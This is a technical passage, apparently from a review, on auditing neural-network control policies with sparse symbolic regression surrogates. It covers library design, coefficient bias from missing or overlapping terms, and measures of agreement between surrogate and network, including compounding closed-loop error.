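Sparse regression could in principle delete most of the candidate functions, but it has to fit them all first. Fitting them requires at least as many states as functions, and larger libraries contain more near-duplicate columns. De Silva and colleagues advise strengthening the regularisation in proportion to the size of the library.

The usual solution is to compress the inputs before building the library. *SINDy-RL* mentions two options: a linear projection onto a few directions, or an autoencoder, a second neural network that learns a short description of the state. A linear projection keeps the equation readable if the directions have a clear meaning. An autoencoder also gives a short equation, but in variables learned by the second network. Raffa Ugolini, Breschi and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy vs Hard Nonlinearities and Hidden Dynamics*, object to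 a similar use of autoencoders because adding a black box defeats the purpose of an interpretable model.

### A library designed for a chip

An analyst may also restrict the library to suit the hardware. In *Towards Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bakker and Mohammad (2025) wanted a controller small enough for a flapping-wing drone that weighs under 30 grams. They planned to run it on a reconfigurable chip whose arithmetic blocks compute $(A+B)\,C+D$ in one clock cycle, so they built a library entirely from expressions of that form and compared it with ordinary polynomials.

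They tested both on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing up and hold upright. The network receives the sine and cosine of the angle and the angular velocity, and returns a torque between −2 and 2. For each library they fitted surrogates with two sparse solvers, rounded the coefficients to values that suit the chip, and let the rounded surrogates control the pendulum from ten starting positions. The reward is a penalty, so values closer to zero are better.

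| Controller | Terms | Mean squared error | Error after rounding | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | – | – | −169 |
| Polynomial library | 13 | 0.07 | 0.25 | −212 |
| Polynomial library | 56 | 0.02 | 0.69 | −182 |
| Hardware library | 7 | 0.21 | 0.36 | −1,072 |
| Hardware library | 109 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −1,118 |

Rewards varied by more than 100 from run to run, so the polynomial surrogates are hard to tell apart from the network by reward. The hardware surrogates clearly failed, and going from 7 terms to 109 barely reduced their error, as expected if the missing behaviour lies outside the library's span.

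Bakker and Mohammad point to the shared coefficient as a limit, because a single weight on $(A+B)\,C$ forces $AC$ and $BC$ to count equally. A sum of many such terms can remove that constraint. The low degree of the terms is probably the tighter limit. In the equations that the thesis prints for another task, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are single measurements or the number 1, so every function in that library is at most quadratic. Three inputs have only ten monomials up to degree two. If the pendulum library followed the same pattern, its 109 terms were all linear combinations of those ten monomials and could not produce the cubic and quartic terms that the 13-term polynomial used.

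The errors after rounding don't fully fit this explanation. The 56-term polynomial had the largest error but controlled the pendulum best. One possible reason is the torque limit. If a surrogate outputs a torque of 4 where the network outputs 2, the average error rises a lot, but the motor applies the same torque in both cases. The study used one network on one simple task, so it shows that a restricted library can ruin a surrogate, but not how often this happens.

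### Missing inputs and memory

No choice of functions helps if the library lacks a variable that the network uses. For example, suppose a heating controller switches on below 19 degrees, switches off above 21, and stays in its current state in between. At 20 degrees the heater is sometimes on and sometimes off. A formula in temperature alone must return one number there, and least squares returns the average, about 0.5 if the two cases are equally common, even though the controller never applies half power. Adding the previous command to the library solves the problem.

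An auditor of a policy has an advantage here over a physicist, because the network's inputs are known. For the cylinder, the surrogate received the same two numbers as the network. The thousands of other quantities in the simulated flow made it harder to control, but they did not make the network harder to imitate. A network with internal memory is harder to handle because its action also depends on a stored state, which may have dozens of components. If the auditor adds them all, the library grows as in the table above.

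Raffa Ugolini and colleagues encountered both hidden variables and abrupt changes when they tested SINDy on standard engineering datasets. They modelled machines rather than policies, but the regression is the same. One dataset came from a machine that places components on circuit boards, with a head that moves up and down and hits a stop at each end. A quadratic model of the head's position accounted for 76% of the variation in a test recording but missed the flat stretches at the stops. When they added the head's velocity as a second variable, still with a quadratic library, the figure rose to 94%. A method designed for systems that switch between modes had reached 83%. So a smooth library can fit a system with hard stops well on average if it has the right variables, but the average doesn't show how large the model's error is at impact.

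Another dataset came from a simulated oscillator with hysteresis, meaning that its restoring force depends on its past motion and its present position. The force contains products such as $|v|\,z$, where $v$ is velocity and $z$ is a hidden variable, which no finite polynomial reproduces. The researchers knew the form of the equations. They guessed the mass, damping and stiffness, worked out $z$ from the balance of forces, and added absolute values to the library by hand. With the best guesses, the model predicted well on two of the three tests but contained a term that doesn't belong and got the hysteresis loop wrong. With the true mass, damping and stiffness, the regression found the right terms but predicted worse on those two tests. Even this mixed result required a lot of prior knowledge, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what a trained network computes.

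### Limits outside the formula

For switching and saturation there is a simple remedy. The analyst lets the formula take any value and cuts the result off at the actuator's limits afterwards. For the switching controller,

$$\hat u = \operatorname{clip}(100\,x)$$

has one coefficient and an $R^2$ of 0.997, against 0.86 for the cubic with two. It differs from the policy only within 0.01 of the switch.

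The coefficient of 100 is hard to find because clipping makes the output nonlinear in the coefficients, so ordinary least squares doesn't apply. Fitting a straight line to the recorded commands gives $1.5\,x$, and clipping that afterwards raises the $R^2$ only from 0.75 to 0.78. An analyst who can read the network's output before it is clipped can fit that instead, but the fit then depends heavily on differences between commands that are all beyond the limit and have the same effect on the machine. The looser limit of 5 in the swing-up experiment was a compromise between fitting the clipped and unclipped outputs.

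*SD-DPC*, which trains a sparse formula directly as a controller, puts the clip outside the formula and adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent. Where the formula exceeds the limit, a small change in a coefficient doesn't change the action, so the gradient is zero. The sparsity penalty still shrinks the coefficient, and the threshold may then delete a term that the controller needs. To prevent this, the method computes actions with the true clip but computes gradients as if the clip still had a small slope well beyond the limits. If that slope is too large, training responds to changes that the real actuator could never produce. The remedy therefore adds settings that someone has to choose.

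Clipping also changes how an auditor should read the formula. The controllers $\operatorname{clip}(100\,x)$ and $\operatorname{clip}(200\,x)$ are almost the same, so the size of the coefficient means little. The useful information is where the inner formula crosses zero, because the command switches there. For the cylinder, these crossings would form a curve in the plane of lift and its rate of change. A cubic may trace that curve quite well even though it can't reproduce the commands on either side.

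### Pieces and ratios

Another remedy is to add functions with kinks or jumps, such as $|x|$ or a step from 0 to 1. With $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ in the library, a one-term equation reproduces the switching controller exactly.

Adding a step function to the library works when the analyst knows where the controller switches, because least squares can find the step's weight but not its position. If the position is unknown, the analyst can add steps at 20 positions for each of five inputs, but many of these 100 columns will nearly duplicate their neighbours. They still won't capture a controller that switches where $\theta + 0.2\,\omega = 0$, because that boundary depends on two inputs and each step depends on only one. For a network made of piecewise-linear units, the analyst could read the first layer's boundaries from its weights and add 64 matching functions. The library would then contain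 a copy of that layer, which would bring the surrogate closer to the network it was meant to simplify.

Ratios of polynomials can fit sharp bends more accurately than polynomials can. For $|x|$, a ratio with numerator and denominator of degree 10 can keep the worst-case error under 0.001, while the best polynomial of that degree has an error of about 0.028. To fit a ratio $u = P(s)/Q(s)$ by regression, the analyst multiplies through by the denominator to get $Q(s)\,u = P(s)$, which is linear in the coefficients of both polynomials. The procedure has to rule out setting every coefficient to zero, which also satisfies this equation. A variant called SINDy-PI uses this approach for equations of motion. *SINDy-RL* notes that the cart and pole has dynamics of this kind but avoids the method, which needs a more sophisticated optimisation and candidates for both polynomials. If a controller surrogate's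 denominator passes through zero between the sampled states, its command grows without bound there.

### Letting a search build the library

All these remedies depend on the analyst guessing what is missing. *AutoSINDY* (Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) replaces this guesswork with a genetic search. It runs PySR on three small random samples of the data and keeps every formula on the resulting list of trade-offs between accuracy and complexity, including the poor ones, since a poor formula can still contain a useful term. It then splits the formulas into their separate terms and goes through these from simple to complex, accepting a term only if its values are not too strongly correlated with those of any term already accepted. The accepted terms form the library for sparse regression.

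The tests covered six simulated systems with different amounts of noise, with 960 runs per method. A run counted as a success if its equation reached an $R^2$ above 0.99 on a new trajectory. The method succeeded in 89.7% of runs, compared with 45.0% for the best of the established methods, SINDy with a large fixed library of polynomials, sines and cosines. One system contained the term $x_1 \sin(x_0 + x_2)$, which the fixed library lacked. Standard SINDy approximated this term with many products of other functions, and its typical equation for that system had 46 operations, compared with 15 in the true equation.

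These were equations of motion, and noise accounts for much of the difference. Without noise, the fixed library succeeded in 83.3% of runs. A policy's outputs contain no noise, so the gain in accuracy in an audit should be smaller than the headline figures. The new method may help more with finding the right terms. Without noise, it averaged 0.87 on a score that equals 1 when an equation has exactly the true terms, while the fixed library averaged 0.61.

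The search takes longer, a median of 24 seconds against 0.65, and the time grows with the number of variables. It also doesn't remove the problem of choosing a library, because the user must still choose which operations the search can combine. Basiri and Nicholson allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, cosine, squares and cubes. No search limited to those operations would have found the cylinder's switching law, which needs a sign function or a clip. PySR accepts other operations, but the user has to think of adding them.

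The preference for simple terms can also lead the method to choose the wrong term. One of the six systems has a damping term $x_1 \cos x_0$. On small swings $\cos x_0$ stays close to 1, so the term is nearly indistinguishable from $x_1$, and the method keeps the simpler one. In 118 of 160 runs the final equation contained $x_1$ in place of the true term, and 117 of those equations still passed the accuracy test. Larger swings would distinguish the two terms. Someone studying a policy can always query the network at such states, but must first suspect that the simpler term might be wrong there.

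## Can the terms of the equation be read as the policy's own?

Suppose an auditor finds $2v^3$ in a surrogate and writes "the action depends on the cube of speed." Matching the policy's outputs doesn't prove that claim. The AutoSINDY equations that passed their accuracy test with the wrong damping term show why. Terms can mislead because a function missing from the library changes the coefficients of the functions that are there, or because the fit can shift weight between overlapping functions without changing the output.

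### What a missing term does to the others

Suppose the policy's actions at the sampled states are

$$U = \Theta\,\xi + r,$$

where $\xi$ holds the true coefficients of the library functions and $r$ is the contribution of everything the library lacks. Least squares returns

$$\hat\xi = (\Theta^T\Theta)^{-1}\Theta^T U = \xi + (\Theta^T\Theta)^{-1}\Theta^T r.$$

The last term is the bias, which equals the coefficients from regressing the missing part $r$ on the library. It is zero only if $r$ is orthogonal to every library column over the sampled states. Sampling more states from the same range does not shrink it.

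In the hand-worked fit of the five-position cart, for example, deleting the cubic term at the threshold step moved the coefficient of $x$ by $-0.05 \times 34/10 = -0.17$, from −0.90 to −1.07. The missing function can also involve a different measurement. If the policy is $20\,\theta + 4\,\omega$, the library lacks $\omega$, and every sampled state has $\omega = -2\theta$, then the coefficient of $\theta$ is biased by −8 and the surrogate is $12\,\theta$. A reader would underestimate the policy's response to lean by 40%.

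Now take a policy that is exactly $u = x^3$, a library that contains only $x$, and states spread evenly from $-a$ to $a$. The fitted coefficient is

$$\hat\xi = \frac{\int_{-a}^{a} x\cdot x^3\,dx}{\int_{-a}^{a} x^2\,dx} = \frac{2a^5/5}{2a^3/3} = \frac{3a^2}{5}.$$

That gives 0.6 for $a = 1$ and 2.4 for $a = 2$. The $R^2$ is 0.84 for every $a$. Two auditors who sampled these two stretches of track would report equally good fits to the same policy, but controller gains that differ by a factor of four. The policy has no linear term, so neither gain can be read as part of it. Near $x = 0$, the policy hardly responds to position.

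### Testing whether a coefficient depends on the sample

In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a regression coefficient well-specified if its value does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. To test this, the analyst refits the equation several times, each time giving more weight to the data around a different value of one input, and plots the coefficient against that value. If the plot isn't flat, the coefficient from the original fit is an average of different local behaviours. In their regression of homeless counts on the characteristics of Los Angeles neighbourhoods, the coefficient for the share of minority residents was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high.

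A straight-line fit to the policy $u = x^3$ on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 has a slope of 1.35. Refitting on the middle third gives a slope of 0.15, and refitting on either outer third gives 3.15. The slope varies so much across the interval that a single gain is a poor description of the policy.

The test is easier to run on a network than on data from a city, because a network's outputs contain no noise. Buja and colleagues need repeated resampling to judge whether a coefficient has really changed or only varied by chance. With a network, any change in a coefficient beyond rounding error shows that the equation is incomplete. The analyst should use plain least squares, though, because a ridge penalty can make coefficients change with the sample even when the library is complete.

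A flat plot is weaker evidence because, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out, a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range. Between 0.9 and 1.1, a straight line with a slope of 3.0 accounts for 99.7% of the variation in $x^3$. Reweighting also can't reveal a relation that holds in every recorded state. If $\omega = -2\theta$ in all of them, the coefficient of $\theta$ is 12 under any weights, and the auditor has to query the network at new states to find the missing $\omega$ term.

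### Gravity, as fitted to falling balls

The same bias has distorted one of the best-known constants in physics. de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, used SINDy to look for the law of motion of falling balls. In one simulation, the drag on the ball followed a realistic formula that the polynomial library could not reproduce. With a threshold of 0.1, the method returned

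$$\dot v = -6.345,$$

where gravity alone would give −9.8 metres per second squared. The constant had absorbed the average effect of the missing drag. With a threshold of 0.004 the equation gained two velocity terms that could imitate drag, and the constant came back to −9.810.

They also filmed real balls dropped from a bridge about 35 metres high. For one tennis ball drop, the constant term depended on the threshold as follows.

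| Threshold | Terms in the equation | Constant term (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −7.6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | −14.9 |
| 0.005 | 4 | −6.1 |
| 0.0045 | 5 | −2.9 |
| 0.0035 | 6 | 14.8 |
| 0.002 | 7 | 45.5 |

Measurement noise and overfitting each explain part of this, but the constant also changes meaning from row to row. In the first row, it is the average acceleration during the fall. Once the equation contains height and velocity, it is the predicted acceleration of a ball at rest at height zero, a state that no falling ball was in. A surrogate's constant term has the same weakness when the controlled machine never reaches the state where all the inputs are zero.

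To make the results more consistent, the researchers required the equations for all ten balls to share the same terms. Only a constant and a term in $v$ remained. The constants still ranged from −6.7 to −9.8, although gravity should be the same for every ball. The linear term appeared in all ten equations, but it was standing in for a quadratic one, because for most of the measurements the balls were falling fast enough for drag to grow roughly with the square of velocity. Even in noise-free simulations, the method missed an added $v^2$ term and returned nearly the same coefficients as without it.

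### Candidates that overlap

A library can contain every function it needs and still leave the coefficients undetermined. The swing-up network from *SINDy-RL* receives the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and its cubic library contains $x$, $x\cos^2\theta$ and $x\sin^2\theta$. Since $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, the expressions

$$2x \qquad\text{and}\qquad (2-k)\,x + k\,x\cos^2\theta + k\,x\sin^2\theta$$

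give the same force at every real angle, for any number $k$. The same identity links $v$, $\omega$, the sine and the cosine to cubic terms of their own. Of the library's 55 functions, at most 50 are therefore independent on physically possible states.

Ridge regression with a very small penalty resolves the tie by choosing $k = 2/3$, which gives

$$1.33\,x + 0.67\,x\cos^2\theta + 0.67\,x\sin^2\theta.$$

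The response to position doesn't vary with the pole's angle here, though an auditor might read this expression as showing that it does. A threshold of 1 would delete the last two terms and restore $2x$, but a threshold of 0.5 would keep all three. Sparsity doesn't always single out one answer either. The expressions $x\cos^2\theta$ and $x - x\sin^2\theta$ are both short, and no measurement on a real pole could distinguish them.

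Exact identities are rare compared with near ones, which depend on the states in the sample. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, measure both with the matrix

$$M = \tfrac1N\,\Theta^T\Theta,$$

where $N$ is the number of states. If its smallest eigenvalue is zero, some combination of library functions is zero at every sampled state, and different equations fit the data equally well. If the eigenvalue is small, the equations differ only slightly on the sample. An analyst can compute it before fitting anything.

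They tested the idea on a three-variable model of the atmosphere, changing one parameter so that the same equations settled to rest, repeated a cycle or became chaotic. When the model settled to rest, the eigenvalue was zero, and SINDy could not recover the equations from any amount of data, even with a library that held only the true terms. On a small cycle the eigenvalue was 0.00006, and a score that equals 1 for perfect recovery levelled off at 0.64. On a larger cycle and in the chaotic cases the eigenvalue was at least 0.0016, and the score reached 0.99 or more. In another run on the small cycle, they removed every true term from the library, and SINDy still predicted new data with an $R^2$ of 1.00 on two of five trajectories.

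A well-controlled machine resembles the cases that went badly, because it spends most of its time near one state or on one small cycle. The auditor of a network has a remedy when the eigenvalue is small but not zero. Without the ridge penalty and with a suitable threshold, Gallo and colleagues recovered the small-cycle equations perfectly from about 30 noise-free samples. However, they used the true coefficients to set that threshold, which an auditor couldn't do. They also caution that they have not tested whether the eigenvalue alone predicts recovery.

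### When both problems occur together

Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, looked at which wrong terms SINDy selects. They simulated one prey species with two predators, and a network of chemical reactions, and compared the recovered equations with the true ones term by term. For the prey, the true equation was

$$\dot x_1 = 0.2\,x_1 - 0.118\,x_1^2 - 0.1\,x_1x_2 - 0.2\,x_1x_3,$$

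and SINDy returned

$$\dot x_1 = 0.119\,x_1^3 - 0.273\,x_1^2x_3.$$

All four true terms were missing from the equation. In their place were two terms that were strongly correlated with them on the data. Both systems showed the same pattern.

The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, measures the overlap. It is 1 for perpendicular columns of equal length, and it bounds how much a small relative error in the data can grow in the coefficients. It was about 800,000 for the missing and wrong terms in the prey equation taken together. In the chemical network it reached $10^{18}$, more than ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve.

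Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, reach a similar diagnosis using the Fisher information matrix, which for this regression is $\Theta^T\Theta$ divided by the noise variance. Its small eigenvalues mark the same poorly determined combinations of coefficients, for which the result depends more on the penalty and threshold than on the data. Noise can then make a spurious coefficient larger than a true one, and thresholding deletes the true one. Basiri and Nicholson found an extreme case in which standard SINDy, given noisy data and a library of 50 functions, needed 92 operations to describe a harmonic oscillator whose equation has three.

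Overlap might seem harmless in an audit, where the data are exact. But the missing part $r$ enters the regression exactly as noise would, and the factor $(\Theta^T\Theta)^{-1}$ in the bias magnifies it. Suppose the policy is $20\,\theta + 4\,\omega$ plus a small term outside the library, and that on the sampled states $\omega$ departs from $-2\theta$ by only 1% of its usual size. The two columns, scaled to equal length, then have a condition number of about 200. If the extra term supplies 1% of the force and happens to rise and fall with those small departures, the fit returns

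$$32\,\theta + 10\,\omega \qquad\text{or}\qquad 8\,\theta - 2\,\omega,$$

depending on the term's sign. This is the worst case, but the surrogate would look excellent by any measure of fit on those states. The second equation gives the response to angular velocity the wrong sign.

A common suggestion is to replace the monomials with orthogonal polynomials, which are designed to be uncorrelated. Feng and colleagues found that this often failed, and sometimes increased the correlation, because each family of polynomials is uncorrelated only for one distribution of data. Legendre polynomials, for example, need uniformly distributed states. When they sampled each system to suit the polynomials, SINDy recovered every equation in both systems.

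They note that such sampling is often impractical in real biological experiments. It takes almost no effort with a network, but evenly spread states have the same drawback for fitting as the dense grid that Zolman and colleagues avoided. An auditor may need one set of states to fit the surrogate and another to test its terms.

### What could "the policy's own terms" mean?

The examples so far have used invented policies with known formulas, but a trained network has no such formula to recover. A network built from piecewise-linear units is linear on each of many small regions, so its third derivative is zero wherever it exists. It therefore contains no cubic term in speed, even if $v^3$ describes its output well over a wide range.

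Even a policy with an exact formula has no unique list of terms. The Legendre polynomial of degree three is $P_3 = (5x^3 - 3x)/2$, so

$$x^3 = 0.6\,x + 0.4\,P_3.$$

The policy has no linear term when written in monomials but has one with a coefficient of 0.6 when written in Legendre polynomials, and both descriptions are correct. If the states are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the Legendre coefficient stays the same whether or not $P_3$ is in the library.

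Buja and colleagues reject the phrase "omitted variables bias" for regressions that only describe an association. They regard the slopes from a small regression and a larger one as two different quantities, neither of which is the true one. It is reasonable to treat a surrogate's coefficients the same way. They summarise the network over a set of states, and they mislead only when someone takes them for more than that.

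An auditor can still make true statements about the network by turning a term into a prediction about its responses. Let $f(v)$ be the action at speed $v$ with all the other inputs held fixed. If $f$ is $c\,v^3$ plus any quadratic, then

$$f(v+3h) - 3f(v+2h) + 3f(v+h) - f(v) = 6\,c\,h^3.$$

The auditor queries the network at four speeds, one metre per second apart, and takes the third difference of the actions, which should be 12 for $2v^3$. The auditor then repeats the calculation from other starting speeds and at other leans. If the answer stays close to 12, the action grows with the cube of speed over that range, whatever the network does internally. If it changes with lean, the equation lacks a term that combines speed and lean.

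Language model researchers have encountered the same problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained sparse replacements for a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. On ordinary data, the replacement learned the layer's actual method. Olah then repeated one data point, with its first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The replacement learned a unit, absent from the original layer, that responded to this point and produced the answer for it. The sparsity penalty favoured this shortcut because it is lower for one active unit than for three.

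Olah presents the note as preliminary, and a toy layer is very different from a controller. But a penalty on complexity and data in which some states recur far more often than others are also common when fitting symbolic surrogates to policies. Olah's partial remedy was to make the replacement match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs, which removed the special unit in this example.

That remedy suits sparse regression because a surrogate's derivatives are also linear in its coefficients, so the analyst can add them as rows in the least-squares problem. On states where $\omega = -2\theta$, outputs alone cannot separate $20\,\theta + 4\,\omega$ from $12\,\theta$, but the network's derivatives there are 20 and 4, which match the first expression. If the surrogate lacks a term it needs, its coefficients can still depend on the range of states, even with derivatives included. For example,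 fitting the derivative of $c\,x$ to that of $x^3$ gives $c = a^2$, which is 1 and 4 on the two stretches of track.

### How much a stable term tells

Defenders of sparse surrogates can fairly point out that some terms recur, with similar coefficients, however the analyst varies the fit. In tests on a chemical oscillator, *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (Prokop and Gelens, 2026) found that SINDy recovered the equations exactly when it had all the variables, low noise and a rich enough library of candidate terms, but failed quickly as those conditions weakened. This is somewhat encouraging for audits, because an auditor who knows a network's inputs and can query it already meets the first two conditions, though they can't be sure the library is rich enough.

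How strongly a term's stability across fits supports reading it as the policy's own depends on what the analyst varied. Resampling the same data is the weakest check. When $u = x^3$ is fitted with $x$ alone, repeated samples of 5,000 states between −1 and 1 give coefficients that typically differ from 0.6 by about 0.005. The $x$ term would appear in every fit, nearly unchanged, even though the policy's formula doesn't contain it. Bao and Kutz show that averaging over resampled fits reduces the variance of the coefficients. Averaging doesn't remove this bias, and a relation that holds at every recorded state also holds in every resample.

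Changing the library is a more demanding test. Once $x^3$ is available, the coefficient of $x$ falls from 0.6 to zero, and adding $x^5$ then changes nothing. Changing the range of states is just as useful, and the analyst doesn't have to guess which function is missing. A coefficient that stays the same under both changes is good evidence of how the network responds over the states tested, although the analyst can only try the libraries they think of.

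Within a single library, the auditor can put a number on the remaining doubt. Suppose two equations both match the policy with a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the sampled states. Their outputs then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on the same measure, and their coefficient vectors $\xi$ and $\xi'$ satisfy

$$\|\xi - \xi'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(M)}},$$

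where $\lambda_{\min}(M)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. For $x$ and $x^3$ on evenly spread states from −1 to 1, that eigenvalue is about 0.017. With an error of 0.05 newtons, the coefficients could differ by as much as 0.78. If a fitted coefficient is larger than this limit, every equation from the same library that fits as well must contain the term, with the same sign. A coefficient of 0.3 would not pass, even if it appeared in every resample.

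The data often determine a combination of terms much better than the individual terms. The equations $20\,\theta + 4\,\omega$, $32\,\theta + 10\,\omega$ and $8\,\theta - 2\,\omega$ have different coefficients, but all three equal $12\,\theta$ when $\omega = -2\theta$. An auditor who has only states where this holds can report with some confidence that the policy pushes with 12 newtons per radian of lean while the pole recovers from a light knock. The auditor would need further queries to the network to find how much of that push depends on lean and how much on angular velocity.

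## How should agreement with the network be measured?

Reports on symbolic surrogates often give a single figure for agreement with the network. Some figures compare individual actions at chosen states, while others compare whole runs of the closed loop. A surrogate that closely matches the network's individual actions can still produce runs very different from the network's.

### Averages over sampled states

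Mean squared error is the average squared residual over $N$ sampled states,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi(s_i)-\hat u(s_i)\big)^2,$$

and $R^2$ compares it with the variance of the network's own actions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi(s))}.$$

Mean squared error and $R^2$ can both hide a rare, large error. For example, the cart network pushes the wrong way near the right-hand stop. If one in 10,000 sampled states lies in that region and the surrogate is off by 20 newtons there, the mean squared error rises by only 0.04. If the network's forces have a standard deviation of 2 newtons, $R^2$ falls by 0.01, which few readers would notice.

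$R^2$ also depends on how much the control force varies across the sampled states, and it varies less when the machine is barely moving. If the surrogate's residuals are about 0.2 newtons, $R^2$ is 0.99 on states where the forces have a standard deviation of 2 newtons, but 0.36 on states near balance, where the standard deviation is 0.25 newtons. The surrogate is equally accurate in newtons in both cases, so an auditor who receives only an $R^2$ should also ask for the error in the units of the action.

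In a closed loop, the order in which errors occur matters, and neither average records it. Suppose the controlled system shrinks any deviation by 5% per step, and every residual has the same small size. If the residuals always point to the right, the deviation builds up to 20 times that size, but if they alternate between right and left, it stays at about half that size. The mean squared error is the same in both cases. Smooth surrogates of abrupt controllers tend to make one-sided errors. The cubic fitted to a switching controller, for example, pushes too weakly at every state close to the switch.

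### Counting equal actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as a full push left or a full push right. For these, an analyst can report the share of sampled states at which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. That share needs a baseline, because if the network pushes right at 95% of the states, a surrogate that always pushes right agrees with it at 95% of them.

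The share of matching actions also gives every state equal weight, although a wrong action does far more harm in some states than in others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves that this can be badly misleading by constructing a task of $T$ steps and two imitators of an ideal policy. One imitator differs from the ideal policy at a share of steps that shrinks like $1/T$, yet earns no reward. The other differs at a large share of steps but earns almost the full reward, so ranking the two by matching actions puts the worse one first.

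Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested whether two controllers can be compared by their descriptions instead of their actions. Liu trained eight networks independently on a cart-and-pole task with two actions, and divided the state space into 256 cells by splitting each of the four measurements into four bins. For each network, a program then wrote rules of the form "in this cell, push left", keeping a rule only if the network had chosen that action in at least 70% of the recorded cases in that cell. The overlap between two networks' rule sets, defined as the number of rules they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.56 over all pairs.

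For one pair, the overlap was 0.58, and the rules gave the same action in all 77 cells that both sets covered. Liu then ran the two networks on 10,000 new states, half from each network's own runs. The networks gave the same action in 51.4% of these states. Guessing each network's most common action would have been right 51.3% of the time, so knowing what one network did gave essentially no information about the other. In its own tests, one network balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, while the other averaged 131.

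Liu suggests that the cells may be too coarse, since two networks can follow the same rule for a cell and still differ at most states inside it. The rules also came from training runs, when the networks still chose actions partly at random, which may have widened the gap. The study compares two networks, so it doesn't measure how well a surrogate matches the network it came from, but it is evidence against inferring similar behaviour from similar descriptions. For this reason, Liu splits auditability into six tests, including rule coverage and agreement on fresh states, and reports that passing one did not imply passing another.

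### The largest error

A safety proof needs the worst-case error over a region $R$ of states,

$$\max_{s\in R}\ |\pi(s)-\hat u(s)|.$$

Sampling gives only a lower bound on the largest disagreement, because a state outside the sample may be worse. For the cart, a grid with 100 values per input has 100 million states. A computer can check them all for a small network, but it could still miss a fault narrower than the grid spacing. With 17 inputs, the same grid would have 10^34 states, which is too many to check.

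Worst-case error can also be too strict. Suppose one switching controller reverses direction at $x = 0$ and another at $x = 0.001$. Between those two positions, one commands full left and the other full right, so their error is the largest possible, yet they would run most machines almost identically.

### Comparing whole runs

An auditor can also run the surrogate in closed loop in place of the network and compare the two controllers' returns from the same starting states. Return reflects only what the reward function includes, and it sums a whole run into one number.

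A more specific measure is whether the two controllers agree on a safety property. From each starting state, the auditor runs both controllers and records whether each one keeps the system out of the unsafe set. The auditor has to compare the results start by start, because controllers with equal crash rates can still disagree. If each crashes in 5% of runs but never from the same start, they disagree in 10% of runs. It also matters which controller crashes, because a surrogate that crashes where the network doesn't raises a false alarm, while one that stays safe where the network crashes leads the auditor to miss a fault.

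Sample size limits this measure as well. If neither controller crashes from any of 500 random starts, the true crash rate of either could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Recording only whether each run crashed also doesn't show how close it came to the unsafe set.

### Why small errors grow

Measures of single actions and measures of whole runs come apart because the surrogate's actions decide which states it meets next. A simplified pole shows how far apart they can get. Ignore the cart's position and suppose that the lean obeys

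$$\ddot\theta = 16\,\theta - u,$$

which is roughly right for a pole just under a metre long on a light cart. The network applies $u = 20\,\theta + 4\,\omega$, and the pole returns to upright. If it starts with $\omega = -2\theta$, that relation holds for the whole recovery, so on such runs the surrogate $\hat u = 12\,\theta$ from the earlier examples has a residual of exactly zero at every state and an $R^2$ of 1.

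With the surrogate in charge, the equation of motion becomes $\ddot\theta = 4\,\theta$, and its solution is

$$\theta(t) = \frac{2\theta_0+\omega_0}{4}\,e^{2t} + \frac{2\theta_0-\omega_0}{4}\,e^{-2t}.$$

If the pole starts with exactly $\omega_0 = -2\theta_0$, its motion under the surrogate has no growing part, and it recovers as it does under the network. If it starts with a lean of 0.05 radians and an angular velocity of −0.099 instead of −0.1, the surrogate's first push differs from the network's by 0.004 newtons. After three seconds, the lean under the surrogate is 0.1 radians, twice its starting value, and is growing more than sevenfold every second. Under the network, the lean after three seconds is about 0.0001 radians.

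In imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy an expert, one mistake can lead to more, a problem called compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain the classic bound on it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An imitator that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the states the expert visits can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average in a run of $T$ steps, because one mistake may take it to states unlike any the expert visited. For example, an imitator that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring at each step until its first mistake, and errs at every step after that, makes about 370 mistakes on average in a run of 1,000 steps, compared with the one mistake expected from its error rate on the expert's states.

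That bound counts right and wrong actions. With continuous actions such as forces, every action is slightly off, and the error can grow faster. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies how large the trajectory error, which appears when the imitator runs, can be for a given on-expert error, which is measured on the expert's states. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the ratio of trajectory error to on-expert error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Their result holds even for some systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, and for any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from the expert's runs. Sparse polynomials are smooth and deterministic, so the result applies to those fitted only to the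 expert's runs.

Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The recorded runs don't contain enough information to tell which system the imitator is in, and each expert's policy destabilises the other's system. In a simulation of such a case, a controller that did nothing started with larger errors than the trained imitators, but its errors didn't accumulate, and it eventually did better than all of them.

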